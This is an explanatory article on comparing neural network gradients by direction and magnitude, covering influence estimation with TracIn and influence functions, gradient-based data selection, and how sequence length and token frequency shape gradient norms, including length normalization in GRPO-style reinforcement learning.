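# Comparing neural network gradients by direction and by magnitude

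## What is compared when two gradients are compared?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the network produces an output for an example, and a loss function turns the gap between that output and the right answer into a single number, the loss. The training procedure then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss, using the gradient. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss, one for each parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased. Gradient descent multiplies this list by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

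Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples, takes the step and discards them. A researcher can also compute the gradient for one example and keep it. This per-example gradient is

$$g(z) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z;\theta),$$

where $z$ is the example, $\theta$ the parameters and $\ell$ the loss. It describes how training on $z$ would change the network. If two examples have similar gradients, training on either one changes the network in a similar way, so comparing gradients is one way to ask whether two inputs teach the same thing.

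In a language model the examples are sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The kind of training determines which tokens the loss includes. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) computes the loss only over the answer, not the prompt, because instruction tuning (training a model to respond to requests) updates the model on answers alone.

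A sequence of $T$ tokens has $T$ token gradients $g_1, \dots, g_T$, one for the loss on each predicted token. Two common methods combine them into a single sequence gradient. Sum reduction adds the token losses, so the sequence gradient is $g_1 + \dots + g_T$. Mean reduction averages the losses, which divides this vector by $T$. Both methods give the same direction, but the gradient norm (the vector's Euclidean length) is $T$ times as large under sum reduction. This is one of several reasons why norms vary with sequence length.

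*Select or Project?* (2026) describes building the gradient vector by laying the derivatives for all the weight matrices end to end, so a model with seven billion parameters gives a vector with seven billion entries. Most researchers shrink this vector before making comparisons. A random projection to a few thousand dimensions approximately preserves the dot products between vectors, and Kim and colleagues keep 16,384 dimensions.

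### From one training step to a dot product

Call the training example that receives a score the candidate, $z$, and the example it is to be compared with the target, $z'$. Suppose the model takes one step of gradient descent on the candidate with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g(z).$$

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss on the target after a small change of parameters by a straight line through its current value:

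$$\ell(z';\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx \ell(z';\theta) + g(z')\cdot(\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta).$$

The dot here is the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$\ell(z';\theta_{\text{new}}) - \ell(z';\theta) \approx -\eta\; g(z')\cdot g(z).$$

So one small step on the candidate changes the loss on the target by about minus the learning rate times the dot product of their gradients. The step lowers the target's loss if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative. Because the dot product is symmetric, a step on $z'$ changes the loss on $z$ by the same amount, to first order, as a step on $z$ changes the loss on $z'$.

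The derivation assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each component of the gradient before taking a step (a form of preconditioning), so the rescaled vector replaces the gradient in the formula.

The straight line predicts the change in loss quite well for a single step. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, tested it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They compared the predicted and actual changes in loss, step by step, for 100 test images and found a correlation of 0.978.

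Errors in first-order estimates accumulate over a training run. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) carried these estimates through to the end of training, with a correction for the optimiser, and compared them with the results of retraining with the example left out of one step. For GPT-2, a small language model, the rank correlation was 0.84 at their lowest learning rate and 0.73 at a rate ten times higher. For a small image network, it fell from 0.79 to 0.09 as the learning rate rose a hundredfold. The dot product is therefore a sound estimate of what one step does, but a much rougher one of what an example contributed to a finished model.

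### Two norms and a cosine

Any dot product splits into three factors:

$$g(z)\cdot g(z') = \|g(z)\|\;\|g(z')\|\;\cos\phi,$$

where the double bars stand for the norm and $\phi$ is the angle between the vectors. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and -1 when they are opposed. Dividing the dot product by both norms leaves the cosine alone, and this quotient is the cosine similarity.

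A network with two parameters is enough to see the factors at work. Let the loss on the target be half the sum of the squares of the two parameters, and let the parameters currently stand at (4, 3). The loss is then 12.5 and the target's gradient is (4, 3), with norm 5. Here is what one step on each of four candidates does, at a learning rate of 0.1:

| Candidate gradient | Norm | Cosine with target | Dot product | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
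|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1.0 | 5 | -0.50 | -0.495 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 0.6 | 30 | -3.00 | -2.50 |
| (-3, 4) | 5 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.125 |
| (-4, 0) | 4 | -0.8 | -16 | +1.60 | +1.68 |

The candidate (0.8, 0.6) points in exactly the target's direction, while (0, 10) points well away from it. Yet a step on (0, 10) lowers the target's loss about five times as much, because its norm is ten times larger. The dot product ranks (0, 10) first and cosine ranks (0.8, 0.6) first, and both rankings are valid. The dot product estimates how much a step on the candidate would lower the target's loss, while the cosine estimates how much it would do so if every candidate moved the weights by the same distance.

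The last two columns also show that the linear prediction is off by 0.005 for the candidate with norm 1 and by 0.5 for the candidate with norm 10. The error grows because the first term that the Taylor expansion leaves out scales with the square of the candidate's norm. High-norm candidates get the largest scores, and, other things being equal, those scores are the least accurate.

Two unrelated directions on a plane can easily have a cosine of 0.6, but in a space with thousands or billions of dimensions they are almost always close to perpendicular. When Kim and colleagues compared sets of questions that shared neither a task nor an answer format, the average alignment was -0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.008. Even a modest positive cosine therefore suggests that two gradients are related, though how they are related still has to be explained.

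### TracIn and influence functions

Most uses of these quantities come from training data attribution, which tries to estimate how much individual training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. The obvious method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), these retraining methods now require too much computation to be practical even for small models, and gradient-based methods try to estimate the same effect without retraining.

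TracIn, the method that Garima and colleagues introduced, applies the one-step formula again and again. In its ideal form it follows the training run and, each time the candidate comes up, records how far the loss on the target falls. If training uses one example at a time, these amounts, added over all training examples, equal the target's total fall in loss from the start of training to the end. Nobody can afford to replay a long run in this way, so the practical version works from $k$ checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved along the way:

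$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\; g_i(z)\cdot g_i(z'),$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ the learning rate at that stage.

Often an outside researcher has only the final model. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) point out that TracIn then reduces to a single dot product, which they call Grad-Dot, with a cosine variant, Grad-Cos. They argue that such a score approximates the effect of including the candidate example when training the final model a little further. It cannot recover the candidate's effect earlier in training.

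Influence functions are older and start from a different counterfactual. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from robust statistics to modern machine learning. Suppose the candidate counted for slightly more in the training set, and training again found the parameters with the lowest total loss. The rate at which the loss on the target would change is

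$$-\,g(z')^{\top} H^{-1} g(z),$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. This is a dot product with a matrix in between. The inverse Hessian enlarges the components of the gradient along which the training loss is nearly flat, because the other examples put up little resistance to movement there.

The derivation requires a strictly convex loss and a model that sits exactly at its minimum. Deep networks meet neither condition, but Koh and Liang still found the estimates informative on a small convolutional network. The matrix is also enormous, so Anthropic's *Studying large language model generalization with influence functions* (2023) approximated it to estimate influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters.

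Influence functions and TracIn can disagree even without approximation error. If the training set contains two copies of a document, deleting one may change almost nothing, so an influence function can give each copy little credit. TracIn credits both because the loss on the target fell each time training used either copy.

### Other uses of the comparison

The calculation used for attribution can also select training data. Each example in a pool is scored against a few examples of the desired skill, and the model is trained on the highest-scoring ones. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) scored a pool of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples this way and kept the top 5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, Llama-2-7B scored 50.2 after training on the selected examples, compared with 46.5 after training on a random 5% and 51.6 after training on the whole pool. *LESS*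 uses TracIn's sum but replaces the dot product with cosine similarity, because the dot product favoured short answers.

Researchers who train one network on several tasks compare the gradients of whole tasks' losses to look for conflict. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two tasks as conflicting when the cosine between their gradients is negative. In that case, its method removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other. Otherwise, it leaves both gradients unchanged. *GTA* (2025) applies the same test to a language model's supervised and reinforcement-learning losses, and keeps only the reinforcement-learning part when they conflict.

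Yu and colleagues also measure the similarity of the two magnitudes, separately from the angle, as $2\|g_i\|\|g_j\| / (\|g_i\|^2 + \|g_j\|^2)$, which is 1 for equal norms and approaches 0 as they diverge. They argue that a negative cosine is harmful only when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) provides evidence that the sign of the cosine alone predicts little. It counted conflicting pairs of gradients throughout training and found that their presence did not correlate well with the model's performance.

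### Which factor carries the information?

The dot product of two gradients depends on the norm of each and the angle between them. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) notes that, in attribution for music-generating models, a training example can score high through either a large gradient norm or close alignment, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

Sometimes researchers need the norm itself. Garima and colleagues tested TracIn by using it to find images they had deliberately mislabeled. They ranked each training image by its influence on itself, which depends on the gradient's squared norm because that is the dot product of a gradient with itself. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with fewer than half for the other methods tested. Cosine similarity could not have produced a useful ranking, since every gradient has a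 cosine of 1 with itself.

When Garima and colleagues looked for the training texts that had affected one particular prediction, misclassified examples turned up as strong influences on many different test examples, because their high loss gave them gradients with a large norm. The researchers filtered these examples out to get a clearer pattern. But loss is also relevant to measuring influence. When Koh and Liang removed the factor that gives high-loss points more weight from their formula for logistic regression, it overestimated the influence of many training points.

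Dividing by the norms removes the large-gradient problem. *Grad Detect* (2026), which uses gradients to detect false statements by language models, chooses cosine similarity because magnitude fluctuates with sequence length and vocabulary. This is a reason to distrust the norm, but it doesn't establish that the angle is reliable. Xia and colleagues interpret the alignment of gradients as a sign of shared reasoning skills, whereas Kim and colleagues found that it followed the format of the answer much more closely than the task. A researcher who wants to know what a network learns about one input from another therefore has to determine whether that information is in the norms, the cosine, or only the product of the two.

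## Why does a gradient's norm depend on the length of the sequence?

A long answer and a short one can teach a network the same thing but have gradients with very different norms. Part of the difference comes from whether the loss is a sum or a mean over tokens, but using the same one for every sequence does not make norms comparable across lengths. Token gradients point in many directions, so they partly cancel when summed or averaged, and the amount of cancellation depends on the number of tokens.

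### Shared signal and token noise

Xia and colleagues describe a simple model of this cancellation. Suppose that every token gradient in a sequence is the sum of a component common to all the tokens, which might reflect the topic, and random noise that differs from token to token:

$$g_t = s + n_t.$$

Let $m$ be the norm of the sequence component $s$. Let the noise vectors $n_t$ be independent of each other, with an average of zero and an expected squared norm of $v$, which is their total variance over all parameters. Under mean reduction, the sequence gradient is then

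$$s + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} n_t.$$

To get its expected squared norm, multiply this vector by itself. The product of $s$ with itself is $m^2$, and the products of $s$ with the noise average zero. That leaves the products of noise vectors with each other, all divided by $T^2$. There are $T$ products of a noise vector with itself, each averaging $v$, and $T(T-1)$ products of two different noise vectors, which average zero because the vectors are independent. So

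$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_{\text{mean}}\|^2 = m^2 + \frac{v}{T}.$$

Under sum reduction, the expected squared norm is $T^2$ times as large:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_{\text{sum}}\|^2 = T^2m^2 + Tv.$$

For example, let $m = 1$ and $v = 100$, so that the noise in a single token gradient is ten times as large as the shared component. The typical norms (the square roots of these expressions) are then:

| Tokens | Norm under mean reduction | Norm under sum reduction |
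|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 33 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 141 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 1,049 |

Longer sequences have smaller gradients only when the loss is averaged over tokens. When the loss is summed instead, the gradients of the same sequences grow with length.

The noise and the shared component contribute equally to the norm at $v/m^2$ tokens, which is 100 here. In much shorter sequences noise dominates, so the mean-reduced norm falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ and the sum-reduced norm grows as $\sqrt{T}$. In much longer ones the shared component dominates, so the mean-reduced norm levels off at $m$ and the sum-reduced norm grows in proportion to $T$. The same algebra applies to batches of examples. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives that the noise in a batch of $B$ examples falls as $1/\sqrt{B}$, and *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*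 (2018) defines a "noise scale", the batch size beyond which larger batches help less and less.

The model also explains why short candidates dominate a ranking by dot product. Under mean reduction, a candidate's expected dot product with a fixed target is $s\cdot g(z')$, which does not depend on $T$, so short candidates don't score higher on average. Their scores do vary more, because less of their noise has cancelled. A researcher who keeps only the top few percent will therefore select many short candidates whose noise happened to point towards the target.

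### Measured norms

Three groups have measured gradient norm against sequence length, all with mean reduction. Xia and colleagues found a strong negative relation between the gradient norms of instruction-tuning examples and the number of tokens in the completion across their datasets. The norm of the update that Adam would make also fell quickly with length. A smaller gradient still makes a smaller contribution to the update even though Adam divides each component by the root of a running average of its past squares, because one new gradient barely changes that average, as Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*.

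Nikdan and colleagues also checked whether the relation holds throughout training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples from Tulu V2, a collection of instruction data, and saved a checkpoint every ten steps. At each checkpoint they computed the correlation between gradient norm and the number of tokens in the loss. The correlation was consistently negative on all four datasets they tested, so the effect isn't limited to a model that hasn't yet seen this kind of data. However, a correlation coefficient gives only the sign and strength of the relation, not the shape of the curve.

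The best evidence for how the norm changes with response length $T$ comes from *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which uses a small model's gradients to choose which larger model should write its training data. The paper finds that the norm falls roughly as $1/\log T$ and multiplies each gradient by $\log T$ to compensate. This correction is mild. The larger models' average responses ranged from 138 tokens for one Gemma model to 332 for one Qwen model, and over that range $\log T$ grows by 18%, whereas $\sqrt{T}$ grows by 55%. Even after the correction, the concise Gemma responses gave the small model very large gradients.

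None of this tests the formula for sum reduction. He, Luo and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing it in *VL Norm*, a reinforcement learning paper. They sampled 128 responses to one mathematics question from Qwen2.5-7B, computed the sum-reduced gradient of each, and measured its squared distance from the average of all 128. In the last layer's attention weights, this squared distance grew in proportion to the length of the response, as the term $Tv$ predicts. A large component shared by all the tokens would have made it grow faster, with the square of the length.

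### Is the decline too slow?

If noise were all there was, a tenfold increase in length would cut the mean-reduced norm by 68%. Going from 100 to 1,000 tokens, $1/\log T$ falls by only 33%. But the shared component slows the decline in the token-noise model too, so the fair comparison is with the whole formula. Here are the three curves, each scaled to equal 1 at 100 tokens:

| Tokens | Noise alone, $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Full model, $m=1$, $v=100$ | $1/\log T$ |
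|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.35 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Between 100 and 300 tokens, the last two columns are almost equal. They differ only for very short and very long sequences, where the full model levels off and $1/\log T$ keeps falling. Panigrahi and colleagues' result therefore rules out pure noise, but it is weak evidence against the model as a whole.

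The assumption of independence is easier to dispute, and Xia and colleagues doubt it because the tokens in a text are related in meaning. When the noise in different tokens is correlated, the $T(T-1)$ cross products no longer average zero. If tokens come in runs of ten, with identical noise within each run, a sequence of 1,000 tokens has only 100 independent noise vectors, and its mean-reduced norm in the example above is 1.41 instead of 1.05. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) makes a similar adjustment for dependent training data, replacing the number of samples in the variance with a smaller "effective" number.

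The correlation's effect on the curve depends on how far it extends. If it disappears after a few dozen tokens, the noise still eventually shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, but from a higher starting point. If it is equally strong between all pairs of tokens, its effect is indistinguishable from that of a larger $m$. If it fades slowly with distance, the decline is persistently slower. Dependence can also reduce the noise. In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), each batch is drawn without replacement from a finite dataset, so the cross products are slightly negative and the noise reaches zero once the batch contains every example.

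The cross products average to exactly zero when a model samples each token from its own probabilities. The expected gradient of the next token's log-probability, given all the tokens before it, is then zero, a standard identity that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) write out in an appendix to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The gradients of different tokens are therefore uncorrelated, however closely the tokens are related in meaning, and the shared component is also zero. The responses in He and colleagues' study came from the model itself, which may be why their data fit the noise term so well, although they also multiplied each gradient by a factor that depends on the reward. The other three groups used text that the model had not written. A model can make the same mistake repeatedly on such text, for instance by giving American spellings too much probability throughout a British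 text, and those errors add up instead of cancelling.

Panigrahi and colleagues explain the dependence on length without cancellation. They suggest that longer outputs contain a larger share of unimportant tokens, which add little to the gradient. Suppose an answer with ten informative tokens is padded with 90 tokens that the model predicts almost perfectly. The padding adds almost nothing to the sum, but mean reduction divides by 100 instead of 10, so the norm falls by about a factor of ten. Under sum reduction, the norm would barely change.

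Later tokens also have more text before them, which may make them easier to predict. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) provides some indirect evidence by varying the number of worked examples in the prompt. On two synthetic tasks, involving bitwise and string operations, the gradient norm fell significantly as the number of examples grew. There was no significant trend on two others, arithmetic modulo 10 and the Caesar cipher. So extra context can shrink the gradient without adding tokens to the loss.

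An experiment could separate cancellation from padding by averaging the gradients of $k$ randomly chosen tokens from one long output, then repeating this for larger $k$. The mix of easy and hard tokens stays the same on average, so any decline in the norm has to come from cancellation. If this decline is smaller than the one between short and long outputs, the rest reflects differences in what those outputs contain. This matters when correcting for length, because the number of tokens is enough to correct for cancellation, but correcting for padding requires knowing which tokens they are.

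### How a batch weights its sequences

A training batch combines many sequences, and there are two common ways to average their token losses. Sequence-level averaging takes the mean within each sequence and then the mean across sequences. Token-level averaging adds up all the token losses in the batch and divides by the total number of tokens.

In a batch with one sequence of 10 tokens and another of 1,000, sequence-level averaging gives each sequence half the weight, so a token in the short one counts 100 times as much as a token in the long one. Token-level averaging weights all 1,010 tokens equally, which gives the long sequence 99% of the weight. With $m = 1$ and $v = 100$, the short sequence's contribution to the sequence-averaged gradient has norm 1.66, about three times the long sequence's 0.52. In the token-averaged gradient, the long sequence's contribution has norm 1.04, about 32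 times the short sequence's 0.03.

In training data attribution, the candidate's gradient should have the same scale as it had in training if the dot product is to predict the effect of a training step. If training averaged over all the tokens in a batch, each sequence entered the step with its sum-reduced gradient, divided by a number common to the whole batch. Scoring the candidates with mean-reduced gradients then understates the effect of the long ones. If training used sequence-level averaging, the mean-reduced gradient is the right one, and a short example's gradient did enter the step with its large norm. Xia and colleagues see the preference for short examples as a reason to select individual tokens, since some tokens in a sequence help and others don't, rather than as a failure of the influence formula. They consider that selecting tokens requires too much computation for large models,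 so they use cosine similarity instead.

The problem largely disappears when all sequences have the same number of tokens. In pretraining, developers usually pack text into blocks of a fixed size, so dividing by the block size scales every gradient by the same factor. Liu and colleagues suspect that dividing by length carried over from there into reinforcement learning, where responses vary in length and so the divisor varies too.

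### The same choice in reinforcement learning

To train a model on problems with checkable answers, developers have it write a group of responses to each question and reward the correct ones. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. The update raises the probability of every token in a response if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It uses sequence-level averaging, which divides each response's token losses by the number of tokens in that response.

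Liu and colleagues showed that this division has opposite effects on correct and incorrect responses. Each token of a short correct response gets a larger push upwards, so the model learns to be brief when it is right. The division also favours long wrong answers, because their tokens get a smaller push downwards. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token that one of 100 tokens does. They found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO they examined, although the formula for PPO, an older algorithm, does not include it.

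Their fix, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, and drops the division by the standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO, the growth levelled off, and incorrect responses on the test problems were much shorter. Because Dr. GRPO changes two things, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the length divisor. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on both correct and incorrect responses gave longer outputs than training on correct ones alone, as one would expect if weak penalties on long wrong answers cause the growth.

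*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, chose token-level averaging because sequence-level averaging made it harder to learn from good long solutions and penalised gibberish and repetition in long responses too weakly. When the developers added their changes to GRPO one at a time, token-level averaging raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 41 to 42. All the changes together raised it from 30 to 50. The developers kept token-level averaging mainly because it made training more stable.

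For a group with one response of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, and a maximum of 3,000, the three methods give these weights:

| Method | Divisor | Weight of a token in the short response | Weight of a token in the long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Each response's own token count, then the number of responses | 1/200 | 1/2,000 |
| DAPO | Total tokens in the group | 1/1,100 | 1/1,100 |
| Dr. GRPO | The maximum, then the number of responses | 1/6,000 | 1/6,000 |

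All else being equal, DAPO's and Dr. GRPO's gradients for this group have the same direction but different norms. GRPO's gradient has a different direction because GRPO changes the relative weights of the responses' gradients in the sum. A divisor that only rescales the gradient of a single sequence therefore affects the direction once training combines several sequences.

Both repairs are now common. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, presents them as standard, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default algorithm. It is less clear how much the original bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is modest in GRPO, where the contributions of correct and incorrect responses roughly balance, and more serious in GSPO, a variant that accepts or clips whole responses. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models*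 (2025) compared training on only correct responses with training on only incorrect ones, and found the same pattern of results when it repeated the comparison using the unbiased version of GRPO.

There is also a case for giving long responses less weight. If the variance of a response's gradient grows with its length $T$, as He and colleagues measured, then the least noisy way to combine several estimates of the same quantity is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, here $1/T$. Their method uses these weights, or a softened version of them, rescaled to a fixed total. On an arithmetic puzzle task, DAPO with this method reached the same accuracy in 375 steps as DAPO alone did in 1,000.

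He and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, yet in its full-strength form it gives the responses in a group the same relative weights as GRPO. The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about length. He and colleagues treat the gradients of short and long responses as estimates of the same true gradient that differ only in noise. Liu and colleagues treat length as part of what the model is learning to produce, so a weight that depends on length changes what the model learns. Liu and colleagues have the stronger argument here, since the model's output determines when a response ends. Still, the faster training suggests that the reduction in noise can be worth the bias.

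## Why does a gradient's norm depend on how common the tokens are?

The token-noise model assumes that all the token gradients in a sequence have the same expected norm. In real text their norms differ widely, because a token to which the network assigned a high probability has a much smaller gradient than one to which it assigned a low probability. Rare tokens often get low probabilities, so gradient norms also vary with token frequency.

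### From prediction error to gradient

At each position, the last layer of a language model produces a vector $h$, the hidden state, which represents the text so far. The output matrix $W$ has one row $w_j$ for each token $j$ in the vocabulary. The dot product $z_j = w_j\cdot h$ is that token's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

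If $y$ is the token that actually came next, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Now differentiate with respect to one logit, $z_j$. The first term gives -1 if $j$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. The second term gives $e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is $p_j$. So the gradient at the logits is

$$r = p - \mathbf{1}_y,$$

where $\mathbf{1}_y$ is the one-hot label, a vector with a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere.

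The correct token's entry in $r$ is $-(1-p_y)$, and the other entries are positive and sum to $1-p_y$. The norm of $r$ is therefore close to $1-p_y$ if the model spreads its remaining probability over many wrong tokens, and $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y)$ if it puts all of it on one.

| Probability of the correct token | Loss | Norm of the logit gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
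| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 to 1.27 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 1.00 to 1.41 |

The gradient's norm is about ten times as large at a token probability of 0.001 as at 0.9, although the loss is 66 times as large. The norm rises by only 11% as the probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001. It is therefore much smaller for well-predicted tokens than for the rest, but nearly the same for fairly surprising and extremely surprising tokens.

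The same error $r$ determines the gradient of every parameter. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026) write out the gradient for each row of the output matrix:

$$\nabla_{w_j}\ell = r_j\,h.$$

A training step moves the correct token's row of the unembedding matrix towards the hidden state $h$. It moves every other row away from $h$, in proportion to the probability the model gave that row's token. The gradient norm over the whole matrix is $\|r\|\,\|h\|$, where $r$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct token.

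Everything below the output matrix receives the error through that matrix:

$$\nabla_h\ell = W^\top r = \sum_j p_j w_j - w_y.$$

This is the average output row, weighted by the model's predictions, minus the correct token's row. Backpropagation then multiplies this vector by each lower layer's derivatives. Glentis and colleagues show that a lower layer's gradient is a sum over the vocabulary, in which each $r_j$ multiplies a matrix that does not depend on which token came next. Halving every entry of $r$ while keeping everything else fixed would therefore halve the gradient in every layer.

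Below the output matrix, the gradient's norm also depends on which tokens the model confuses. Suppose the model divides its probability equally between the correct token and one other, so that the logit gradient has norm 0.71. If the two tokens' output rows have norm 1 and are perpendicular, the gradient at the hidden state also has norm 0.71. If the tokens are instead near-synonyms, such as "big" and "large", and their rows have a cosine of 0.9, the norm is only 0.22, because the rows nearly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Confusing near-synonyms then has less effect on the lower layers than confusing unrelated words.

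### Rarity and surprise

These formulas contain a token's probability in its context, but not its frequency in the corpus. Frequency still matters because models tend to predict rare tokens badly. When Glentis and colleagues divided the vocabulary into ten groups by frequency, the two rarest groups had a higher loss than the other eight during training. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model in which every layer can look up the current token's identity, and reports improvements over an ordinary model with one billion parameters. The size of these improvements implies that the ordinary model's average loss was about 7.8 on the rarest tenth of the vocabulary and 2.8 on the most common tenth, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.0004 and 0.06.

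A rare token can still be easy to predict. In an article about Teotihuacan, a model may often give the name a high probability. When a tokenizer splits a rare word into pieces, the later pieces may be almost certain even if the first was hard to predict. Common tokens can also be hard to predict, for instance when "not" unexpectedly reverses a sentence's meaning.

A token's position also affects the gradient's norm. In *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, Liu and Yang (2024) note that large gradient norms occur mainly in the first tokens of a sequence. The model has little context there, so even a common word may be hard to predict.

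None of these studies measured how the gradient norm of a single occurrence varies with token frequency. The claim that a rare token's occurrences have larger gradients is inferred from the measured losses and the formula for $r$, so it holds only on average.

### Large for each occurrence, small in total

Some papers report that rare tokens receive too little gradient, while others report that they have the largest gradients. Most of the conflict comes from adding up different things. Imagine a rare token that occurs 10 times, with a gradient of norm 1 each time, and a common token that occurs 10,000 times with a gradient of norm 0.2:

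| Quantity | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Average norm per occurrence | 1 | 0.2 |
| Sum of the squared norms | 10 | 400 |
| Norm of the summed gradients, if they are independent | 3.2 | 20 |
| Norm of the summed gradients, if the rare token's all agree and the common token's cancel in pairs | 10 | 0 |

The rare token comes out ahead in the first and last rows and behind in the middle two.

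The papers that add up gradients add them up for the parameters that belong to one token. In a language model, each token has a row in the input embedding table, which the model looks up whenever it reads the token, and a row in the output matrix, which it uses to predict the token. Some models use one table for both. An input row receives a gradient only when its token is in the batch, so a rare token's row gets little training.

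Jaiswal and colleagues calculate how much less squared gradient norm a rare token's input row accumulates than a common token's. They take token frequencies from WikiText-103, a collection of about 120 million tokens of Wikipedia text, and assume training on 200 billion tokens in batches of 16,384. A token that occurs once in WikiText-103 would then come up about 1,660 times in training, and one that occurs a million times would come up 1.66 billion times. Allowing the squared norm of a single gradient to vary by a factor of ten, they conclude that the rare token's row accumulates at most a hundred-thousandth as much as the common token's.

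The paper's inequality supports a smaller gap. Training lasts about 12 million steps, and the common token occurs in practically every batch, about 136 times on average. The lower bound for its row counts each batch only once, however often the token occurs in it. With the paper's numbers, the inequality limits the rare token's share to about 0.14%, a gap of nearly three orders of magnitude. The larger gap would follow if the gradients of separate occurrences were uncorrelated, but the derivation does not show that they are. Both gaps are in squared norms, so the gaps in norms are half as many orders of magnitude.

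Jaiswal and colleagues measured the embeddings of a trained model, not the gradients themselves. Rare tokens' input rows had smaller norms than common tokens' rows, and with further training the rare tokens' norms shrank while the common tokens' norms grew. This fits the idea that rare rows receive little useful training.

Glentis and colleagues measured the gradients of the output matrix's rows while training a 130-million-parameter model on web text, in batches of about half a million tokens. The rows of frequent tokens had larger gradient norms. Early in training, the model gives most tokens a tiny probability, so a row's gradient comes mainly from the positions where its token is the correct answer. Their theorem shows that the expected squared norm of the batch-averaged gradient then grows at least in proportion to the token's frequency. A token 100 times as common would have a row gradient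 with a norm at least ten times as large.

This imbalance limits how fast plain gradient descent can learn, because a learning rate high enough for most rows is too high for the rows of the most frequent tokens. Adam's rescaling largely evens out the updates. Glentis and colleagues instead capped the size of each output row's gradient and of each layer's update. On a one-billion-parameter model, using both caps reduced the loss of gradient descent with momentum from 57% above Adam's to 3.5% above it.

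Unlike its input row, a rare token's output row receives a gradient at every position in the training data, as Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) explain in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*. The token's few occurrences pull the row towards their hidden states, and every other position pushes it away. Each push is tiny, but together the pushes can outweigh the pulls. The researchers trained a small transformer on WikiText-103 and weakened the pushes on rare tokens' rows. Perplexity on rare tokens (the exponential of the average loss) fell from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.5.

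When a model is well calibrated, a token's gradients can be large individually and still sum to zero. Suppose a token follows a certain context once in 1,000 times, and the model correctly gives it a probability of 0.001. The one occurrence contributes $-0.999\,h$ to the gradient of the token's output row, and the other 999 cases contribute $0.001\,h$ each, so the total is zero.

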